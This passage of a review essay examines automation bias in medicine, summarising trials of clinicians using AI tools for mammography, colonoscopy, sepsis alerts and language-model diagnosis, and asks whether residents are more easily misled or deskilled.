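The radiologists' scepticism about AI therefore did little to protect them from wrong advice. The result also complicates the case for a ban, because a resident who phones a colleague instead of opening a chatbot may defer just as readily. The choice of adviser still affects how often the advice is wrong, and a colleague may also ask the resident questions about the case.

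Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who can see why a model reached its answer can spot a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this idea with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the predictions shown to them came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

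Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighted areas should have revealed the bias, but a clinician has to understand what they mean, look at them carefully and be willing to overrule the model because of them. These results cover one kind of explanation, and a written argument might work better or worse.

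### Benefits in large trials

Experiments with planted errors are designed to detect harm. Trials in working clinics test whether that harm outweighs the benefit at real tools' error rates, and so far it has not for two image-reading tasks.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination for risk so that a single radiologist could read the low-risk ones. Sánchez reports that with AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

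Those figures could have masked over-reliance. If radiologists had trusted a low AI score and missed cancers they would otherwise have seen, many of those cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers, which women or their doctors find between screenings. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's planned test of non-inferiority, which required that the rate with the AI be no worse than the rate without it by more than a margin fixed in advance.

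The MASAI trial does not rule out automation bias among its radiologists. They may well have missed some cancers because the AI gave a low score, and found more because it gave a high one. The total number of cancers found matters more to a patient or a clinic, but that result came from specialists using one well-tested tool for one question, with two readers still checking the riskiest images. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it can't show whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

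The evidence for computer-aided colonoscopy is similar. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were smaller than 10 millimetres, and neither trial followed patients for long enough to show whether finding them prevents cancer. Sánchez also cites a study in which doctors who had routinely used such software found fewer adenomas without it than they had before they started using it.

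Colonoscopy suits decision support well. The doctor is already looking at the spot the software marks, can examine it within seconds, and usually sends any tissue they remove to a pathologist, so a false mark has little consequence. The older mammography software also produced many false marks, but its readers had to judge each one from the same ambiguous film, and no second test corrected them if they sent a woman with cancer home.

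### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice, as the Copenhagen dispatchers did with the cardiac-arrest alerts. Even in the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct warnings and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8% of scenarios, sometimes explaining that it was the patient's usual dose.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which excessive or irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to dismiss all alerts, including those that matter. The evidence for it is thin, although it is a familiar complaint in hospitals. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues found a working definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews of alerts, and that review measured alert fatigue by counting the alerts.

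Many researchers instead use the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. But the rate may be high only because most of the alerts deserved dismissal. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which doctors wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other kinds, although they overrode some other kinds more often overall. If tired doctors had been dismissing everything, the rates would have been similar for every kind of alert. The doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, and showing fewer alerts would not correct that. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a large, lasting fall from clinicians' initial rate of appropriate responses. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

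The Epic Sepsis Model shows how a tool can give clinicians reason to dismiss its alerts. Epic sells the electronic record system that many American hospitals use, and the model checks each patient's record for signs of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold used in the test, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis and 17% of those who did not.

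Those two figures make the model look more accurate than it is in practice, because few patients have sepsis. In 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had it, and the model flagged 22 of them. It also flagged about 159 of the other 934, so about 88% of its 181 alerts were false. A nurse who investigated every alert would have good reason to start skipping them.

The same tool can also lead to omission errors. It gave no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, so a doctor who was reassured by the lack of an alert would be more likely to miss sepsis than one working without the tool. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not how doctors responded to it, so it is unknown how many made either kind of error.

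People may disregard good advice for reasons other than false alarms. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, gave 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments 20 chest X-rays each. Half showed a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The AI marked every pneumothorax correctly and raised no false alarms. Physicians first answered that there was no pneumothorax in 339 readings of the harder X-rays. After seeing the AI's mark, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of those readings and did not in the other 128, or 38%.

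That 38% is probably an overestimate of how often the physicians dismissed the alert. The second question asked only whether they would order a scan, and a physician could have accepted the AI's diagnosis but thought a scan unnecessary. About 30% of answers were hard to reconcile with each other, which suggests the questions confused people. Still, the alerts changed many physicians' minds, but a good number did not change theirs, although every alert in the experiment was correct.

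### Where over-reliance is more likely

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The mammography studies fit this, since readers did worst on cancers the software had not marked. The prescribing experiment fits less well. Of the decisions students would have got right alone, they got about 56% wrong when alerts were missing and about 61% wrong when alerts were false. Missing warnings may be more dangerous than false ones mainly in work like screening, where nearly every case is normal and nothing else prompts the reader to look again.

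Clinicians' uncertainty is a more consistent guide to automation bias than the difficulty of the task. Goddard cites research in which physicians were more likely to accept a system's advice when they had less confidence in their own diagnosis. A clinician who is sure of an answer can weigh it against the machine's. In the prescribing experiment, students were no more likely to follow wrong alerts when they had eight medicines to enter than when they had three, and interruptions made no difference either. But the longer lists hardly increased their errors without alerts, so they may not have been much harder. The interruptions may also have been easy to recover from, because the half-finished order was still on the screen afterwards.

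An easy check helps only if the clinician makes it. The colonoscopy software marks tissue in the image, so the doctor can hardly avoid looking at it, but the prescribing students had to open the drug reference, find the relevant warning and compare it with the patient's history. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so a record that a resident opened the right page would not prove that they had checked the advice.

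A tool's accuracy affects whether people tend to trust it too much or too little. Goddard cites one estimate that a tool stops being useful, or people stop using it, once its reliability drops below about 70%. The Swedish ECG software was right 91% of the time and the Epic alerts 12% of the time, so doctors seem more likely to accept the ECG software's errors and to ignore correct Epic alerts.

How advice is presented also matters. In studies that Goddard reviewed, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen, and relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an updated level of confidence with each piece of advice. Pilots handled an imperfect system better when it described the problem than when it told them what to do. Warnings have a mixed record. The instruction to "always double check" was evidently too weak for the prescribing students. In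 *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about the drawbacks of a CAD tool did not reduce over-reliance, but a stronger message with firmer instructions did.

A machine's errors are easier to reject when they are unlike the ones people make. Goddard describes an image-reading study that found no automation bias, largely because the software's false alarms fell where no human observer would have suspected anything. The ECG machine's false diagnosis of a heart attack was much harder to dismiss, because the patient had chest pain and a doctor could have made the same mistake.

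## Evidence from generative models in diagnosis and treatment

Older decision-support tools give a doctor a flag, a score or a short label, while a generative model gives a whole argument for its conclusion. The doctor has to check the facts in that argument against the chart, then decide whether they support the conclusion. That amounts to solving the case again, so a doctor who checks properly may save no effort.

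A chatbot also answers almost any question, which makes its reliability hard to know. Researchers in Sweden could count how often ECG software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, but no such figure exists for a chatbot because its accuracy varies with the disease, the details the doctor enters and the wording of the question. A doctor who has seen it get ten pneumonia cases right has learned little about how it will do with a rare kidney disease.

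### Planted errors and AI-trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch a chatbot's mistakes. This is the Lahore group that planted a false diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in a case of myasthenia gravis. Between June and August 2025, they gave six written cases to 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

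Each physician had 75 minutes and could use conventional references and, if they chose, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received then scored the answers, giving credit for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

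| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group contained no error. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the 14-point average difference means a difference of about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors was about 40 points among those who did consult it.

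Both calculations rest on assumptions that may be wrong. A physician who spotted one error may have become suspicious and rejected good advice on a case without planted errors, in which case part of the difference would be under-reliance. The physicians also resisted or never saw many of the errors, and by the same reasoning they still ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

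The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have. In an earlier trial from the same university, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, AI-trained physicians who had only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If the 44 physicians would have done as badly without AI, even advice that was wrong half the time helped them. But physicians with a language model scored 71.4% in the earlier trial, well below the 84.9% that physicians with unaltered advice scored in the later one, so the later cases may have been easier.

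The trial also did not include physicians without AI training, so it cannot show how much the course reduced automation bias, if at all. It shows only that physicians who took the course were still susceptible. It therefore gives residency programmes no evidence that an AI-literacy course would work in place of a ban. The Lahore researchers have since tested another remedy, a behavioural nudge, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

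### Ordinary access to a model for diagnosis

Other researchers have let doctors use a model with its natural mix of right and wrong answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, 50 American physicians, 24 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the clinical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4.

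Access to GPT-4 hardly improved the physicians' median score, which was 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

This trial compared a chatbot with ordinary references, which is the comparison a residency programme needs. Residents had the same medians as the whole group. But the result is less decisive than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from four points worse with GPT-4 to eight points better, so a useful benefit is still possible. The 92% came from only three runs through the cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians had no training in prompting. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the reason physicians gained so little.

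GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have mostly found clear gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, and showed about half of them suggestions from GPT-5. The table compares these results with those from Lahore and the simulated consultations in Spain.

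| Trial | What the comparison group could use | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Usual references | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Usual references | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | Usual references | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
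| Bentegeac and colleagues | Nothing | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Nothing | 65% | 75% | Not clearly different from doctors |

The percentages are comparable within a row but not between rows, because some trials graded a doctor's whole line of reasoning, while the kidney and Spanish trials counted how often the correct diagnosis was among three that the doctor named. The comparison groups in those two trials could not look anything up, so the trials probably overstate what a resident loses under a ban. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* also reports a significant improvement with access to GPT-4o in a comparison of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, some with access and some without. All these results call for some caution, because *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a substantial risk of publication bias, so trials with disappointing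 results may never have been published.

The trial in Pakistan, which found the largest gain, compared physicians who had access to a model with physicians who did not. Both groups had taken the training course, so the trial did not test the effect of training, although some, including Bentegeac and colleagues, have taken the result as evidence that training is what makes a model useful to doctors. A simpler explanation for the contrast with GPT-4's results in America is that the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve, since the comparison group scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the American trial.

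The kidney trial is the most informative of these about when doctors change their minds, because the kidney doctors in the AI group answered both before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor ended up with the correct diagnosis in only 85 of them (48%).

Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so there was no incorrect suggestion to resist. If GPT-5 was wrong in about 23% of the 69, as it was overall, only about 16 of them tested for automation bias. One failure in 16 is still a good result, though it comes from very few cases.

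Before they saw any suggestion in this trial, doctors in the AI group included the correct diagnosis only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never had AI. Assignment to the groups was random, so the gap may be due to chance. Doctors in the AI group may also have tried less hard on the first answer because they knew help was coming. If they did, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within that group exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate.

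Cusacovich and colleagues found that the Spanish doctors' accuracy was about 44 points higher with AI on the hardest quarter of cases and about eight points lower on the easiest quarter. This fits the idea that a tool mainly harms people on cases they would get right alone, but luck probably produced some of the pattern. The researchers classed a case as easy when the doctors without AI got it right in that same experiment. If those doctors got a case right by luck, it counted as easy and the AI group looked worse by comparison.

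### Following and ignoring a more accurate model

In four of the five trials in the table, the model alone outscored the doctors who were using it. Models also did better in other comparisons, including the one between o3 and internists. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* reports that models outscored clinicians in Rwanda and cost less than a five-hundredth as much per response.

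Models outperform clinicians less consistently in work that resembles ordinary practice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies in which models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. A review that large must include many older models, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. Its finding about realism is harder to dismiss, because vignettes leave out the work of finding the relevant facts.

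Even a model that is better on average will be wrong in some cases where the doctor is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to count these cases. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, only three of them residents, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before answering and displays the passages it cites. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

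Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Their relative AI reliance was 64% and their relative self-reliance was 65%, so they were about as good at accepting correct advice as at rejecting incorrect advice.

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. A physician who copied every answer without reading it would therefore have beaten the average physician in the study by about five points. One who always knew which of the two was right would have reached 94%. Physicians fell short of that ideal in 84 decisions:

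- In 61, the physician was wrong at first and did not take CORA's correct answer.
- In 17, the physician was right at first and gave way to a wrong answer from CORA.
- In six, the physician gave up a right answer even though CORA had chosen it too.

Ignoring good advice thus led to more than three times as many wrong answers among these physicians as following bad advice did. A general warning to distrust the system could have saved at most 17 answers, and would have put at risk the 110 that physicians corrected with its help. The physicians lacked a way to tell the system's good answers from its bad ones. However, this count treats all errors alike, and a hospital might reasonably worry more about an error the software caused than about one it failed to prevent.

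The cited passages were supposed to help with that, but they only partly did. When CORA was right, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 34% if they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only eight of 23 if a passage seemed to support it.

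No passage can have shown that a wrong answer was right. But a passage may concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and a doctor who is reading quickly can mistake it for one that does. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so the passages may not have caused the switches. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier both to see support and to switch. The numbers are also small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a link to a source is as good as a check, since these physicians had to read and rate every passage before they could change an answer.

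A model's stated confidence may not separate good answers from bad either. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model did about as well as the specialists in the main analysis, but its confidence score did not reliably indicate when it was right.

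### Treatment planning

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but several treatment plans may be acceptable for the same patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule found by chance in a hospital patient. The nodule could well be cancer, but the best next step depends on the patient. It may be an immediate biopsy for someone who is unlikely to come back, or repeated scans for someone with a limited life expectancy. A model can take such facts into account only if the doctor knows them and types them in.

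A bad plan is therefore harder to catch than a bad diagnosis. A plan can follow the guideline for the disease and still be wrong for the patient, and later tests may not reveal the mistake. The trial with the false ECG printout also showed that advice can change what residents do without changing how they interpret the evidence.

Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians, about a quarter of them residents, five cases that experts had designed to have no clear right answer. Everyone could again use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The scores were low because points were given for every reasonable consideration that a panel of experts could think of, and no physician would mention them all in the time available.

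Physicians using GPT-4 matched the model alone here but fell well short of it in the diagnostic trial, possibly because a doctor can add a good suggestion to a plan without giving anything up, whereas accepting another diagnosis means admitting that the first was wrong. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists other possible reasons, including the type of task, the information available and the scoring.

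The trial's scoring is a serious weakness for studying automation bias, because physicians gained points for good ideas and lost none for bad ones. A physician who copied a harmful suggestion from GPT-4 along with three sensible ones would have scored well. Language models also write at length, and a longer answer has more chances to earn points. The trial is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 helped physicians think of more things that matter, but not that they avoided its mistakes.

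*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a test in which researchers marked doctors' decisions on emergency stroke treatment as correct or incorrect. With the model's support, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% among junior stroke specialists and from 60% to 85% among doctors from other specialties. Expert specialists showed no significant gain, probably because they were already making good decisions.

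A tool that diagnoses well may not plan treatment well, and vice versa. In *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making*, residents, GPT-4o and a specialised system called ReasonAgent diagnosed eye disease about equally well, but ReasonAgent scored higher than GPT-4o on treatment plans. A programme that allows a tool for one of these tasks because it tested well would need separate evidence to allow it for the other.

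### Trials in working clinics

All the results described so far come from written or simulated cases. The largest test with real patients is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe with a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool read their notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal along with its advice.

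Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of about 4,700 patients whose clinical officer had the tool, and for 2.0% of a similar number whose officer did not. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated slightly fewer failures with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool probably had no large effect in either direction, though the trial was too small to detect rare but serious harm.

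Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes rated both the diagnoses and the treatment plans more highly when the officer had the tool. This evidence is weaker than it seems because officers could copy the tool's text into their notes, so the higher ratings may reflect better writing rather than better thinking.

In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most urgent kind, and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate in about 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, followed part of it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. Good advice often went unused in these clinics, as it did in the kidney trial.

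*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A statistical classifier could not tell the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on others, and the researchers took this as compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the result would have been the same if the specialists had never read the chatbot's output. Comparing whole sets of notes could also easily miss a few cases where a wrong suggestion changed the diagnosis.

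*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed an earlier version of the Kenyan tool, with more worrying results. Physicians read 1,469 records from 2024 in which a clinical officer had asked the tool for advice. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 records (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine or left out an important diagnosis. In 67 of those 115 (58%), the officer's final notes at least partly reflected that advice. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

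The officers acted on good advice less often. Their first notes raised a safety concern in 547 records, and after consulting the tool they removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of these (22%). Agweyu and colleagues concluded that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than beneficial guidance.

Much of the gap between 58% and 22% may reflect a reluctance to change course rather than a preference for bad advice, which would be a powerful argument for a ban if doctors everywhere shared it. Officers usually carried on whatever the advice, changing nothing in 62% of the records. When the researchers later audited the cases with the most serious concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer could "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice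 meant changing the plan. The tool could still have done harm in those cases, because an officer who was unsure about a wrong prescription may have stopped worrying once the software endorsed it.

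## Whether trainees are at greater risk

Several trials of generative AI included residents, but few of those trials compared them with experienced doctors. Educators need to know whether trainees follow wrong advice more often than senior doctors do, and whether using AI stops trainees from learning. The answers could differ, because a student who is easily misled may still learn a lot from a chatbot, and a resident who safely uses an accurate one for three years may finish training unable to diagnose without it.

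### Following wrong advice

The clearest evidence that junior trainees are more easily misled comes from a study in Ankara, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read descriptions of mammograms and ultrasound scans for 15 invented breast-imaging cases, but saw no images. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, as a percentage, and a sentence interpreting it. The researchers made two versions of each case, one with an estimate that experts agreed with and one with an estimate at least 33 percentage points away from the first. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

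Ten of the residents were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed dedicated training in breast radiology.

| Residents and task | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, correct management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early residents, correct BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced residents, correct management | 90.7% | 89.3% |
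| Advanced residents, correct BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% |

When the AI's estimates were wrong, the advanced residents made one fewer correct management decision out of 75, and the early residents made 24 fewer. The early residents' accuracy fell most on cancers, when the AI underestimated the risk. They chose the right management in 12 of those 25 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was right.

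Early residents were somewhat less confident in the estimates when they were wrong. Their median confidence on a five-point scale was four for right estimates and three for wrong ones, while advanced residents' fell from five to one. As with the false ECG printout, advice could also change what residents did without changing how they read the findings. In about a fifth of the cases where residents put the findings in the right BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the management that the estimate implied.

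The study had only ten people per group. The advanced residents had both more years of training and a specific course in breast imaging, so the study can't show which of the two protected them. It also had no unaided group, so we don't know how often the early residents would have chosen the right management alone. If the figure is 60%, the break-even formula implies that the AI would help them as long as it was right in more than about 46% of cases. At 70%, the threshold rises to about 77%.

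A Swedish study did measure unaided accuracy, and its results are less worrying for trainees. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of children's eardrums and asked whether each showed an acute infection, fluid without acute infection, or a normal ear. Participants then judged the same photographs in a different order, with suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from an AI. Three of the 21 suggestions were wrong.

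| Experience | Number | AI right: accuracy alone | AI right: accuracy with AI | AI wrong: accuracy alone | AI wrong: accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

On the three photographs in the last column, students were 21 points less accurate than experienced doctors before they saw any advice and 19 points less accurate afterwards, so their lower score there does not show that they are more gullible. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 points in every group, and right ones raised it by 14 to 17. For both students and the most experienced doctors, advice would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 56% of the time. The simulated AI was right 86% of the time.

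By another measure, more experienced doctors did slightly better. Hedman and colleagues looked at cases where a participant was right at first and the AI then suggested a wrong answer. Based on their figures, doctors with up to five years' experience abandoned about 55% of those right answers, compared with about 47% for doctors with at least 11 years. Some of these changes were probably inconsistency, because participants also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. The comparison is also weak because it rests on only three photographs.

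The Turkish and Swedish results may differ because of how well the senior participants knew the task. The advanced residents in Ankara had trained in breast imaging and were right about 90% of the time. The most experienced Swedish doctors misjudged almost a third of the eardrums when working alone. Skill at the particular task may therefore protect a doctor better than years of practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a doctor with long general experience may still know little about a particular kind of case. Even the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong.

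The most worrying figure about trainees comes from four decisions. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the criteria for autism and then suggests whether the child has it. Twenty-one clinicians, 10 of them still in training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. When the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of their four decisions, while fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. When it was right, trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions and fully trained clinicians in nine of 16.

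In one of the two cases with wrong advice, the researchers accidentally left a sentence in the child's records stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and both trainees who reviewed the case with it got the answer wrong. Three of the four trainees who reviewed it without the software got it right. If the two trainees noticed the sentence, they trusted the software over the records, but two people are too few to support a general conclusion.

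Trainees were also more confident with the software. On a scale from zero to two, their average confidence was 0.70 without it and 1.15 with it, although they were right slightly less often with it (55% against 65%). Trained clinicians' confidence hardly differed. The study is too small to show that the pattern is real, but if it is, it would matter for supervision, because a resident who feels sure is less likely to ask for help.

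### Gains among weaker performers

A trainee who is easier to mislead may still do better with the tool than without it, because less skilled doctors often have more to gain from good advice, as in the stroke-treatment test. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, similarly concludes that resident doctors may benefit from AI but may also be more prone to accept its output uncritically.

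Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who were least accurate at first improved the most.

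Some of that gain probably had nothing to do with the chatbot. Students with low first scores had the most room to improve, and some had been unlucky on the first attempt. The study had no comparison group that ranked the diagnoses twice without AI. It also included no senior doctors, so it can't show that students are more easily misled than anyone else.

Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the chatbot had influenced them. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. The researchers conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students were not asked whether the chatbot had helped. A student who changed an answer after using it and called it influential was probably right about the influence, even if the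 new answer was wrong.

The education company Sketchy describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which misleading AI explanations nearly halved medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations gave no measurable improvement over working alone. If other trials found the same, using AI would risk a large loss of accuracy for little benefit to students. However, Sketchy sells teaching products, and its short account leaves out details needed to judge the trial, such as how difficult the cases were.

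Overall, early trainees get more answers wrong when the advice is wrong. It is still unclear how much of this is because they defer more and how much is because they know less to begin with. Teaching trainees to be sceptical could help if they defer too much, but if they lack the knowledge to recognise an error, scepticism alone could make them reject good advice too.

### How diagnostic skill forms

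An educator might accept some extra errors from a supervised resident who is learning, but not a tool that prevents the resident from learning. How a tool could do that depends on what a doctor learns.

Sánchez describes diagnosis as a mix of fast pattern recognition and slower, deliberate analysis. Experts move between the two. Fast recognition depends on illness scripts, stored patterns that link who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how the disease presents. A script for myasthenia gravis would include drooping eyelids and weakness that gets worse through the day. People can hold only about four items in working memory, so a student who treats every symptom as a separate fact soon has too many to hold at once, while a doctor with a good script can treat the whole pattern as one item.

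Trainees build these scripts mainly by solving cases. A student examines a patient, recalls diseases that could explain the findings, compares them with the evidence and commits to an answer. A teacher or a later test then shows whether the answer was right. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* attributes competence to repeated problem-solving, mental effort and corrective feedback.

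Recalling which diseases could explain a patient's findings tests what a student knows and also gives them practice at remembering it. *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education* (Daniel, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2026) describes this deliberate use of recall, known as retrieval practice, as a proven way to improve long-term retention. A student who asks a chatbot for a list of diagnoses before thinking of any skips this practice. They can still compare the listed diseases with the findings, but they have no answer of their own for anyone to correct. If they commit to an answer before opening the chatbot, they have already practised recall, and the AI's answer can serve as feedback, provided that it is right.

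This theory allows for students sometimes getting help. A student who has never heard of myasthenia gravis can't recall it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes useless or even disruptive once the learner has a working mental pattern. A worked answer from an AI could therefore help a student learning about a disease for the first time but hinder a resident who is ready to practise diagnosing it. Sánchez also reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as biased thinking does, and a chatbot might be good at filling those gaps.

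### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

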